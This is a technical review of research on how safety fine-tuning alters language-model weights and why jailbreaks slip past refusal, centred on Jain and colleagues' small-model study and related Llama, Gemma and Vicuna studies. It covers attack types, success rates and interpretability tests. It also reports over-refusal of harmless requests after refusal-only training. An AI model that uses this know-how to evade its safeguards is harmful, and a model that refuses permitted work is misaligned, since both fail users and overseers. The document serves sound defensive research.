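A fixed null token was a fair approximation of how many developers trained refusal in 2024. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit requests as effectively binary, with the model either complying or refusing outright. For GPT-5 they replaced this with three types of response. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A reply with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets a reward of 0.45, less than the 0.6 for more cautious guidance with 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

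The artificial language has no such middle ground. Its inputs are safe or unsafe, and its outputs are complete answers or strings of nulls. It also doesn't represent a user's intent. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's older o3 model fully answered one technical question but refused a differently worded request for the same information, apparently because the second wording sounded more malicious.

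The uniform refusals might also have shaped the main result. A model that must produce the same token for every unsafe input may need only one strong internal signal to do it. If so, training on this data would probably produce a weight change that depends on few directions, even if models with varied refusals change differently. Comparison with the baseline can't rule this out because the baseline's training contained no null tokens. A version of the experiment with many different refusals would have been a better test.

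"Unsafe" is also only a label in this language. Web text contains a great deal about violence and fraud, so a model trained on it may already represent some requests as harmful before safety fine-tuning. The small model learns the distinction only during safety fine-tuning, as an arbitrary rule about which inputs get a constant answer. The mechanism it learns could be typical of any such rule and have little to do with safety.

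Larger models can pick up artifacts from uniform training data too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. Fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations so strongly that the subject was recognizable even when they processed unrelated text. The study attributes this to overfitting on examples that share one concept, and warns that such models may be poor substitutes for ordinary chat models. Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the effect. Jain and colleagues included safe inputs with normal answers, which probably helps, but all their safety data came from one grammar.

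In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world closer to natural language. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on sentences about invented links between drugs and health outcomes. As with Jain and colleagues' operators and operands, a request is harmful because of how its parts combine. A user may ask what a drug does, even if the answer is heart failure, but may not ask which drug causes heart failure. When Li and colleagues removed every statement of the forbidden type from pretraining, an attack that supplied the start of the reply still obtained harmful answers 30.6% of the time, because the model had inferred them from harmless facts. Such inference has little role in Jain and colleagues' setup, where the model is trained directly on the operators before safety fine-tuning begins.

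## What safety fine-tuning changed inside the model

After safety fine-tuning, the small model answered unsafe inputs with null tokens and still followed instructions on safe ones. Jain and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each safety-tuned model with the instruction-tuned model it started from. They examined the activations, the MLP weights and how sensitive the output was to small changes in the input.

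The 3-by-2 matrix from the earlier example can show the pattern they found. That matrix, W, turns an input (a, b) into (a, b, 0), and the added matrix, ΔW, puts 2b in the third output. Suppose (1, 0) is a safe input and (0.6, 0.8) is an unsafe one, so that b reflects how unsafe an input is. Both inputs have length 1.

If safety training adds ΔW, the safe input still gives (1, 0, 0), but the unsafe input gives (0.6, 0.8, 1.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8, 0). A later layer that responds to the third output will then respond to unsafe inputs but not to safe ones.

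### Two clusters of activations

To measure whether a model separates safe from unsafe inputs, Jain and colleagues defined a separation score:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

Here a(x) is the activation for input x, μ_U is the average activation for unsafe inputs, μ_S is the average for safe inputs, and the double bars stand for length. The score is the distance to the unsafe average minus the distance to the safe average, so a positive τ means the activation is closer to the safe average. The activations come from inside the MLP layer, after the nonlinear function, and a(x) averages them over one or more token positions, starting at the last token of the text.

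If the two outputs in the worked example are the averages of their clusters, the safe output is at distance 0 from the safe average and √(0.4² + 0.8² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.83 from the unsafe one, so its τ is +1.83. The unsafe output has a τ of −1.83. Every activation's τ lies between these two values, because the magnitude of τ never exceeds the distance between the two averages. Without ΔW, the averages would be only 0.89 apart.

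Jain and colleagues averaged τ over many inputs at each of the six layers. In the safety-tuned models, the average was positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning produced a wider gap than supervised fine-tuning, and DPO produced a wider gap at the medium learning rate than at the small one.

The score depends on the labels, and almost any two groups of inputs with different averages will get scores of opposite sign. It also depends on scale, since doubling every activation doubles τ. K-means clustering avoids the need for labels by sorting activations into two groups by distance. In the later layers, these groups matched the safe and unsafe inputs well, especially after DPO or unlearning at the medium rate. The Fisher criterion removes the effect of scale by dividing the variation between clusters by the variation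 within them, and it also rose with safety fine-tuning.

Prompts also formed clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The same prompts did not form clusters in the pretrained Llama-2 7B, so their wording alone can't explain the result. But the chat model had also gone through instruction tuning, which may have produced some of the separation.

Safety fine-tuning also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. To measure shape, Jain and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each cluster:

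Σ_U = sum over unsafe inputs of (a − μ_U)(a − μ_U)ᵀ

The singular values of this matrix measure how much the cluster spreads out along perpendicular directions. After DPO at the medium learning rate, one direction held about 62% of the unsafe cluster's total spread in the last block, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Across checkpoints saved during training, the leading direction of the unsafe cluster grew stronger, while the safe cluster kept roughly the same shape. Supervised fine-tuning and unlearning had the same effect.

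The unsafe cluster was therefore stretched out along one direction. The worked example shows how this can happen. ΔW turns the unsafe inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) into outputs whose third coordinates are 1.2 and 2, so inputs that differed by 0.4 along the second input axis now also differ by 0.8 along the third output axis.

Jain and colleagues also report that the unsafe cluster's effective rank fell, but this measure exaggerates how narrow the cluster is. Effective rank uses squared singular values, and the singular values of a covariance matrix are already squared distances. Suppose one direction holds 62% of the spread and 38 other directions hold 1% each. The squares are 0.3844 for the first direction and 0.0038 for all the others together. The first direction accounts for 99% of the total and the effective rank is 1, even though the other directions hold 38% of the spread.

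### New output directions

Jain and colleagues next looked for the change in the weights that produces the clusters. They concentrated on the first MLP matrix in the last two blocks, where clustering was strongest, and subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from those after it:

ΔW = W_ST − W_IT

Singular value decomposition gives the main output directions of ΔW. For each such direction u, they calculated how much of it the old matrix could not produce. If P is the projection onto the column space of W_IT, this part has length

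‖u − Pu‖ = sin θ

where θ is the angle between u and the column space. A value of 0 means that the old matrix could already produce u, and 1 means that u lies entirely in the left null space. In the worked example ΔW has a single output direction, (0, 0, 1), and W always gives zero there, so the value is 1.

The values were very large for the safety-tuned models, and larger than for the baseline model with ordinary fine-tuning. ΔW moved gradually further into the left null space across checkpoints from 100 to 10,000 training steps. According to the paper, ΔW and the old weights are nearly orthogonal.

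A random direction would also have a large sin θ, so large values are less impressive than they seem. The old matrix leaves at least 576 of its 768 output directions unused, so a random vector's sin θ is about √(576/768), or 0.87. Because the space is so large, about 95% of random vectors would fall between 0.84 and 0.89.

The 99% cutoff for counting the old matrix's directions can raise the chance level further. If the cutoff kept 150 directions instead of 192, a random vector would score about 0.90.

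The evidence for this finding is therefore that the safety-tuned models scored clearly higher than the baseline. Both start from the same original matrix, so the same chance level applies to both.

Supervised safety fine-tuning uses the same loss as the baseline, so the two models differ mainly in their training data. DPO and unlearning also use a different loss, so their differences from the baseline may not all come from safety training, since the type of training can itself affect the geometry of an update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks in Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, and found that supervised fine-tuning rotated the main directions of the weights substantially more. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes a similar pattern from several recent studies, in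 which supervised updates run along the main directions of the original weights and reinforcement learning updates mostly avoid them.

Ordinary fine-tuning updates also differ from random ones. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on matrix with few directions and leaves the original weights unchanged. It found that the add-on overlapped with the original weights more than a random matrix did, though it amplified directions that those weights had not emphasized. An ordinary update used as a baseline may therefore score below chance on a test like this one, and a safety update could beat that baseline without scoring far above chance.

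The null token is another possible explanation. The baseline never had to produce one, and a new kind of output might require new internal directions whatever its purpose. Chat models, by contrast, refuse in ordinary words, which they could already produce.

Some researchers expect safety training to need fewer additions to the base model. *SafeEvo* (2026) proposes a method that updates only the neurons of a refusal circuit already present in that model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Jain and colleagues, because a matrix can gain a new output direction by activating the same neurons in a combination that it could not produce before.

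Jain and colleagues repeated the measurement on the second MLP matrix, which shrinks the 768 numbers back to 192. This matrix could in principle produce all 192 output directions, which would leave no left null space, so the measurement treats weakly produced directions as unused. A high score is much harder to get by chance here than in the first matrix. If 150 directions passed the 99% cutoff, a random vector would score only about 0.47. The safety updates again lay mostly in the left null space, and the comparison again included a baseline.

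For Llama-2 7B, Jain and colleagues subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat weights in all 32 blocks. Most output directions of the difference lay largely outside the column space of the pretrained weights. But the first MLP matrix in each block maps 4,096 numbers to 11,008, which leaves at least 6,912 output dimensions outside its column space, so even a random vector would have about 0.79 of its length there. The paper also describes no Llama baseline with ordinary fine-tuning. The result is therefore consistent with safety fine-tuning working the same way in Llama-2, but is only weak evidence for it.

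### What the abstract means by "null space"

The paper's abstract says safety fine-tuning changes the MLP weights to "specifically align unsafe inputs into its weights' null space", and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps the phrase. This is wrong if read literally. The null space of a matrix contains the inputs that it turns into zero, so if safety fine-tuning moved unsafe inputs there, the layer would produce nothing for them. A matrix that turns 192 numbers into 768 may have no such inputs except zero itself.

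The measurements concern the left null space, which contains outputs. For unsafe inputs, safety fine-tuning adds a component to the layer's output in directions that the old weights could barely produce. The old output remains. In the worked example, the unsafe input still produces 0.6 and 0.8 in the first two places, with the new 1.6 beside them.

The same shorthand appears elsewhere with another meaning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also writes "null space" for the left null space, but of a matrix K whose columns are activations from ordinary, harmless inputs. It requires the safety update Δ to satisfy

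ΔK = 0

so that the update does nothing to those inputs. This is a condition on what the update responds to, while Jain and colleagues' second finding concerns what the update produces.

### Which inputs trigger the change

A new output direction separates safe from unsafe inputs only if the two kinds trigger it to different degrees. If ΔW added the same vector to every activation, the distance between the two clusters would not change. Jain and colleagues therefore tested which inputs ΔW responds to.

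They took the vector a that enters the layer at the last token of the text and scaled it to length 1. For each of the 15 strongest input directions v of ΔW, they then calculated

σᵢ (vᵢ · a)

where σᵢ is the matching singular value. This is the size of the output that ΔW produces through that direction. In the worked example ΔW has one input direction, (0, 1), with a singular value of 2. The safe input (1, 0) gives 2 × 0 = 0 and the unsafe input (0.6, 0.8) gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

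In the last block of the small model, unsafe inputs produced a much larger response than safe inputs, which produced almost none. The difference was clearer with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, and clearer at the higher learning rate. During training, the response to unsafe inputs along the strongest direction kept growing, while the response to safe inputs stayed low. Jain and colleagues also found that some neurons had incoming weights in ΔW that pointed along this direction, and that these neurons contributed most to the effect on unsafe inputs.

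This is the most important finding about the weights because it makes the change selective. It also doesn't depend on how many output directions the old matrix left unused, since safe and unsafe inputs pass through the same ΔW.

The calculation covers only one layer at a time, and later layers could cancel the change or spread it to safe inputs, so Jain and colleagues followed the change through the network. They stacked the activations of many unsafe inputs into one matrix for the model before safety fine-tuning and another for the model after it, and did the same for safe inputs. They then measured how far the main directions of the activations after fine-tuning lay outside the space of the activations before it. The shift was larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, and it grew from layer to layer. Stronger safety fine-tuning methods increased it.

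Llama-2 7B showed the same pattern between its pretrained and chat versions. This result supports the explanation better than the comparison of Llama's weights does, because the safe prompts serve as a control within every layer. Instruction tuning may still have affected safe and harmful prompts differently.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, gave additional refusal training to two full-size models that were already instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the old weights and recorded the largest dot product. When they trained all the weights, as Jain and colleagues did, this value was generally above 0.4. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so these updates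 clearly responded to some of the same input directions as the old weights. With low-rank adaptation, the largest dot product was typically below 0.1, not far above what chance would give for the largest of 64 comparisons.

ΔW can respond to largely the same input directions as the original matrix and still produce outputs in new directions. In the worked example, the matrix already responds to the second input axis before safety training, and ΔW responds to that same axis but produces an output in a new direction.

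Experiments by Mou and colleagues also suggest that selectivity depends on the training data. When they trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on refusals alone, the share of harmful test prompts that the model failed to refuse fell to almost zero. But its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3, and models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. Adding 12,000 ordinary examples to the 4,000 safety examples raised the MMLU score to 63.4 but made the model somewhat less safe. Training on refusals alone with low-rank adaptation kept the score at 53.5. The safety data of Jain and colleagues included safe inputs with normal answers, so training favored a change that leaves safe inputs alone. A developer who omitted those examples might get a much less selective change.

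*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* requires ΔK = 0. This directly enforces the property that Jain and colleagues observed as a result of training, at least for the ordinary inputs that K represents.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The fourth finding concerns the whole model. Jain and colleagues measured how strongly its output reacts to a tiny change in the input, a quantity known as local Lipschitzness:

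Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖

The function f(x) is the score that the model gives to its most likely first output token, before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇ₓ f(x) shows how this score changes as the input vectors change, and its length gives the rate of change in the steepest direction. Moving the input by 0.01 can change the score by about 0.05 if the gradient has length 5, but by only about 0.005 if it has length 0.5.

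Safety fine-tuning lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. The drop was largest for DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues' explanation is that refusals are uniform. The correct answer to a safe input depends on its operators and every token of its text, but the answer to an unsafe input is always the null token, so the input's details no longer matter. This explains the drop better than the rise. The rise may have occurred because the first output token for a safe input now also depends on whether the input is safe.

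The paper infers that a larger drop in sensitivity makes attacks harder, and notes that attacks succeeded less often against the models trained with DPO and unlearning. But these models also had better-separated clusters and a more selective ΔW, so the comparison can't show which property protected them.

This measure may also have little bearing on jailbreaks. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but a jailbreak often rewrites or extends a request. Also, a model stops refusing when another token's score overtakes the refusal token's, which could happen because the competing score rises quickly while the refusal score barely changes.

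### Scaling the weight change up and down

All the measurements so far are comparisons between models or between inputs. To test whether ΔW causes the change in behavior, Jain and colleagues added it to the instruction-tuned weights in different amounts:

W_α = W_IT + αΔW

With α at 0 this gives the instruction-tuned model, and with α at 1 the safety-tuned one. They tried ten values between 0 and 1.5. If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, changing α should change refusal and leave the answers to safe inputs mostly intact. In the worked example, it changes only the third number of the unsafe output:

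| α | Safe output | Unsafe output | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) | 1.20 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 1.6) | 1.83 |
| 1.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 2.4) | 2.56 |

The small model followed this pattern. As α rose, the clusters moved apart and a single direction accounted for more of the unsafe cluster's spread. The activations of unsafe inputs moved further from their positions before safety fine-tuning, and the difference in sensitivity between safe and unsafe inputs grew. These trends continued past α = 1, where no training had taken place.

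Scaling with α above 1 also made jailbreaks less successful on the models with supervised safety fine-tuning, with very little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. The models trained with DPO or unlearning, which had stronger safeguards to begin with, showed no such improvement. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried the same operation on much larger models. It covered twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, all trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and extended the weight change from that training by 10% to 50%. Every model improved on two tests of following general instructions. The tests did not measure refusal, so the study shows only that extending a weight change can strengthen what training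 taught in full-size models too.

Zheng and colleagues' results also fit the idea that extrapolation makes up for training that stopped early. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the full dataset and another on 20% of it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, extrapolation raised the length-adjusted score of the fully trained model from 17.3% to 20.2% and that of the other model from 12.9% to 21.3%. They warn that extrapolation can also amplify unwanted habits picked up in training, such as a preference for long answers. By the same logic, scaling up a safety update might make a model refuse more harmless requests.

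Jain and colleagues also added the ΔW from unlearning to a model with supervised safety fine-tuning, which made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. When they gradually moved the weights from the supervised model to the unlearning model, the success rate of jailbreaks fell slowly and performance on safe inputs stayed the same. The three methods therefore learn weight changes that are similar enough to work together, at least when all the models start from the same weights.

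In Llama-2 7B, the clusters of safe and unsafe activations moved further apart as α rose from 0 (the pretrained weights) through 1 (the chat weights) to 1.5. The paper reports only this separation for Llama, not whether raising α above 1 also made the model refuse more harmful requests or resist attacks better.

These interventions show that ΔW as a whole controls refusal in the small model, but not which part of ΔW does so, because multiplying it by α scales every part equally, including any part in the column space of the old weights. Scaling only the part in the left null space, or only the strongest direction, would have been a more specific test. Arditi and colleagues ran more specific experiments, turning refusal on and off in chat models with a single direction, but they changed activations, so their results don't show which weights safety training had altered.

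## Why disguised inputs were processed as safe

After safety fine-tuning, the small model's weight change, ΔW, responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. When Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements with attack inputs, they found that ΔW also responded weakly to successful attacks. These inputs called for forbidden outputs, but their activations were close to those of safe inputs, and the model followed the instructions as it had before safety fine-tuning.

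A third input in the worked example shows how this can happen. The safe input is (1, 0), the unsafe one is (0.6, 0.8), and ΔW puts twice the second number in the third output. The disguised input is (0.98, 0.2), which also has a length of about 1.

| Input | Output | Part added by ΔW | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | +1.83 |
| Unsafe (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8, 1.6) | 1.6 | −1.83 |
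| Disguised (0.98, 0.2) | (0.98, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | +0.95 |

The disguised output is 1.39 from the unsafe average and 0.45 from the safe one, so its separation score τ is about +0.95 and it counts as safe. The harmful component is still there, but ΔW adds only a quarter as much as it does for the plain unsafe input. If a later layer starts a refusal whenever the third number exceeds 0.5, the model refuses the unsafe input and answers the disguised one.

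The example's two numbers can represent little of a request's content, but the small model's residual stream has 192 dimensions. To carry out a forbidden instruction correctly, the model must still represent what the instruction is, and it can do so along the many directions that ΔW barely responds to. An attack can therefore succeed even if the model represents the request accurately.

### The three measurements

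For the most direct evidence, Jain and colleagues again measured how strongly each activation triggered the 15 main input directions of ΔW. Mixed-text inputs, which combine mostly safe and mostly unsafe text, produced essentially the same response as safe inputs. The other attacks also produced a weaker response than plain unsafe inputs. The researchers then picked an unsafe input at random, modified it to make attack versions, and calculated the total size of what ΔW added to each. ΔW added the most to the original. This comparison keeps much of the input the same, but it covers only single examples.

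The second measurement, cluster separation, showed that attack activations lay closer to safe activations than plain unsafe ones did. K-means clustering separated attack activations from safe ones poorly. The gap between them was smallest for mixed-text inputs and for held-out-operator inputs, which use an operator that the model had learned but that safety fine-tuning never included.

For this measurement, the researchers replaced unsafe inputs with attacks, probably by using the attacks' average instead of the unsafe average in the formula for τ. In the worked example, safe inputs would then score +0.45 and disguised inputs −0.45, compared with +1.83 for safe inputs and −1.83 for unsafe ones. A small gap means that the attacks are close to safe inputs. If the safe and unsafe averages are far apart, those attacks must also be far from the unsafe average.

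Safety fine-tuning made the model's output less sensitive to small input changes for unsafe inputs and more sensitive for safe ones. On this measure too, attack inputs fell closer to the safe group. But the attack and safe distributions did not fully overlap, so the paper's description of attacks as "exceedingly similar" to safe inputs is too strong for this measurement.

One mechanism can explain all three results. When an activation has only a small component along the directions ΔW responds to, ΔW adds little, and the layer's output is close to what the weights before fine-tuning would have produced. The activation therefore stays near those of safe inputs. The model then follows the instruction, so its output again depends on the details of the operators and the text and is more sensitive to them. Because each result would follow from the one before, together they support this explanation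 less strongly than three independent findings would.

The attacked models' accuracy also fits this explanation. The model trained with DPO at the higher learning rate produced 97.2% of the forbidden tokens correctly on mixed-text inputs. If the attack had worked by disrupting the model's computation, the model would probably have made more errors.

Jain and colleagues compared ten strengths of the optimized-input attack. As the attack became stronger, the activations of the attacked inputs moved closer to those of safe inputs, sensitivity moved towards the safe range, and safety fine-tuning changed the activations less. The optimization rewarded only the forbidden output, so the resemblance to safe inputs was a by-product of making the model comply.

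### How often the attacks succeeded

Jain and colleagues measured an attack's success by the share of output tokens that matched the forbidden answer. The test probably supplied the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, so the rate for plain unsafe inputs in the table below is the baseline for judging the attacks.

| Training method | Learning rate | Plain unsafe | Mixed-operator | Mixed-text | Held-out operator |
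|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Medium | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | Small | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | Medium | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | Small | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | Medium | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | Small | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of training method mattered mainly for mixed-operator inputs, which pair a safe operator with an unsafe one. At the medium rate, their success rate was 88.1% after supervised fine-tuning but only 31.5% after DPO and 27.1% after unlearning. Much of this difference exists without any attack, since the supervised model scored 39.8 points higher than the DPO model on plain unsafe inputs, compared with 56.6 points higher on mixed-operator ones. Mixing the operators raised the success rate by 15 to 37 points over plain unsafe inputs, depending on the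 model.

No method gave much protection against the other two attacks, which succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. Raising the learning rate for DPO and unlearning made these two attacks slightly more successful, though it made mixed-operator attacks much less successful. In this setting, stronger training improved refusal only for inputs close to the training examples.

The figures just above 90% may overstate how often the model would have complied without being given the earlier tokens of each answer. Answers are 15 to 25 tokens long, so if the test did supply those tokens, a model could begin every answer with a null token, get everything else right and still score about 95%. That can't explain the rates of 98% and above, which require the first token to be right for most inputs.

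Held-out operators succeeded because safety fine-tuning never showed the model a refusal involving them, so ΔW wasn't trained to respond to them. Jain and colleagues give this explanation in their conference slides, concluding that ΔW fails to generalize to jailbreaks. On this reading, "disguise" is slightly misleading, because the input only has to differ from the unsafe examples in the training data and doesn't have to conceal anything.

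It is harder to explain why mixed-operator inputs bypassed refusal much less often. Both attacks apparently replace one operator of an unsafe input and keep the other. In the DPO and unlearning models at the medium rate, a familiar safe operator left most refusals intact, while an unfamiliar operator removed nearly all of them. If ΔW added up evidence of harm from each operator, the safe operator should have weakened refusal at least as much as the unfamiliar one. ΔW may instead respond to particular combinations of operators, but the study doesn't test this.

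### Whether similarity to safe inputs causes the failure

The evidence so far shows that successful attacks and safe inputs look alike inside the model, but not that this is why the attacks succeed. One reason is that the researchers examined the response of ΔW in the last two of the six blocks, at the token where the model is about to begin its answer. Near the end of the network, activations must already differ between inputs the model will answer and inputs it will refuse, because the final matrix uses them to choose the first output token. Successful attacks would therefore resemble safe inputs there, however they worked. For instance, an attack might change what the attention layers pick up in the second block, and the weak response of ΔW in the sixth would only be a consequence.

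The content of the attack inputs is another possible confounder. Mixed-text inputs include text from the mostly safe group and operators that are safe with that text, so some similarity to safe inputs is expected regardless of what safety fine-tuning did. Held-out operators provide cleaner evidence. Each performs the same mapping as an operator used in safety fine-tuning, so the attack can change the form of an unsafe instruction without adding a safe task.

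Jain and colleagues also compared the distance between the average safe activation and the average attack activation with how accurately the model produced forbidden outputs. In the last three blocks of the safety-tuned models, larger distances went with fewer forbidden outputs. The instruction-tuned model showed no such correlation, but this contrast adds little. That model had never learned to refuse, so it presumably followed nearly all the instructions, and its accuracy would hardly have varied enough to show a correlation.

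It is also unclear whether the analysis includes failed attacks. According to the main text, it covers only successful ones, but according to an appendix, it uses all 1,000 test inputs of each type. This matters most for mixed-operator inputs, which remained further from the safe cluster than the other attacks. If the analysis included failures, the average for mixed-operator inputs would naturally fall between the safe and unsafe groups. If it included only successes, the model answered these inputs even though their activations were less similar to safe ones, so closeness to the safe cluster can't fully explain why it answered.

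Jain and colleagues don't report a comparison of successful and failed attacks of the same type, which would have been more informative. Mixed-operator inputs are well suited to this because the DPO and unlearning models answered some and refused others. If the explanation is right, ΔW should respond more strongly to the refused inputs.

### Interventions that could show cause

To show that activations cause a model's behavior, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two common methods. Activation steering adds or subtracts a multiple of one direction, often at many tokens. Activation patching replaces activations with those from a reference prompt, which allows more targeted changes.

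Because the small model's weights from before and after safety fine-tuning are both available, a researcher could use a form of patching to test whether the weak response of ΔW lets the attack through. For an attack made from a known unsafe input, the researcher would keep the output of the old weights and replace only the part that ΔW adds, using its value from the original input. In the worked example, this would change the disguised input's output from (0.98, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.98, 0.2, 1.6). If the weak response is what lets the attack through, the model should then refuse, and reducing the third number of the unsafe input's output from 1.6 to 0.4 should make it comply.

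Later researchers have applied this two-way test to other models. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes restoring the part of an internal signal that role play had weakened, to see whether refusals increase, and removing the signal from plain harmful prompts, to see whether refusals decrease. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) likewise changes a jailbreak-related direction both ways in models that process images and text, and reports evidence that the direction influences refusal.

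An intervention that restores refusal also needs to be tested on harmless requests, because some interventions make a model refuse almost anything. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's reply. When the researchers put a harm signal back at the reply's tokens only, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every token in the prompt and reply raised these figures to 58% and 40%. Without the harmless requests, the second intervention would have looked like the better repair. A test on the small model would need the same control, and ideally a comparison with a change of equal size in a random direction.

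Steering a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally push harmful prompts towards the harmless region. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect both for steering towards compliance and for steering towards JSON, a data format. The JSON steering moved 58.2% of harmful prompts across the boundary into the harmless region, and both kinds of steering increased the risk of jailbreaks. This is closer to causal evidence than a comparison of activations, but the added vector could also have suppressed refusal in some other way. Results for one type of attack also may not apply to another, since *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* cites evidence that different jailbreak strategies work through different mechanisms.

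Jain and colleagues came closest to such a test when they scaled ΔW. In the example, multiplying ΔW by 1.5 would raise the third number of the disguised output from 0.4 to 0.6, above the refusal threshold of 0.5, and leave the safe output at zero. So the explanation predicts that scaling will stop some attacks, which it did after supervised fine-tuning but not after DPO or unlearning. Perhaps successful attacks on the DPO and unlearning models had almost no component along the relevant directions, so scaling had little to amplify. Scaling also strengthens all of ΔW, so even the result after supervised fine-tuning doesn't show that the attacks' success depended on those few directions.

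The fifth finding also rests on the small model alone, since Jain and colleagues measured no attacks inside Llama.

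## Whether attacks on full-size models also look like safe requests

In the three-million-parameter model that Jain and colleagues trained, successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs. Two studies from June 2024, the month before theirs appeared, tested for this resemblance in chat models with billions of parameters, and later studies have tried many more kinds of attack. None of these studies compared a model's weights before and after safety fine-tuning, so they can test whether attacks resemble safe requests but not whether the weight change ΔW responds weakly to those attacks.

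### How far attacks moved towards harmless prompts

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, studied the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through each model and took the final-layer activation at the last token. They reduced these activations to two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then drew a line from the center of the harmful prompts to the center of the harmless ones and measured where attack prompts fell along it.

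The experiment used three attack methods. One adds an adversarial suffix to the request, one evolves a readable rewording over many rounds of selection, and one has another language model rewrite the request. An attack counted as failed if the model refused or gave an unrelated answer. The table converts the average distances into percentages, with the harmful center at 0% and the harmless center at 100%.

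| Model | Plain harmful requests | Suffix: failed / succeeded | Evolved rewording: failed / succeeded | Model-written: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama-2 13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |

In all nine comparisons on Llama models, successful attacks had moved further towards the harmless prompts than failed ones. The gap ranged from 36 points for suffix attacks on Llama-2 13B to 3 points for the same method on Llama-3 8B. Results on Gemma were less consistent, and failed model-written attacks had moved slightly further than successful ones.

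On average, successful attacks ended up between 45% and 68% of the way along the line from the harmful prompts to the harmless ones. No single point on that line separates successful attacks from failed ones. On Llama-2 7B, failed model-written attacks averaged 59%, further along than the suffix attacks that succeeded.

Lin and colleagues attributed the result for Gemma to its lack of explicit safety training. The difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounted for only 8% of the variation in its activations. But Arditi and colleagues searched many layers and token positions and found a direction that controls Gemma's refusals. Lin and colleagues looked only at the final layer, which may be a poor place to look for Gemma's refusal signal.

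Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured the drop in a harmfulness signal instead. They applied 25 types of attack to 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless versions that kept most of the words. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and a middle-layer activation at the end of the instruction. (Arditi and colleagues had found that the decision to refuse is also visible at this point, so the measure may mix the two.)

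Effective attacks usually lowered the similarity. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, but the size of the drop did not predict how often an attack worked. One attack that hides the request among creative writing tasks caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B and 30% of those to Qwen. In Qwen, a role-play attack lowered the similarity less but worked on 97% of requests.

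These two findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues compared successes with failures of the same method, while Ball and colleagues compared different types of attack, averaging the drop in the harmfulness signal over successful examples only. Within a type, attacks that moved the activation further were more likely to succeed, but the distance associated with success differed between types. Something besides the harmfulness signal must therefore affect the outcome.

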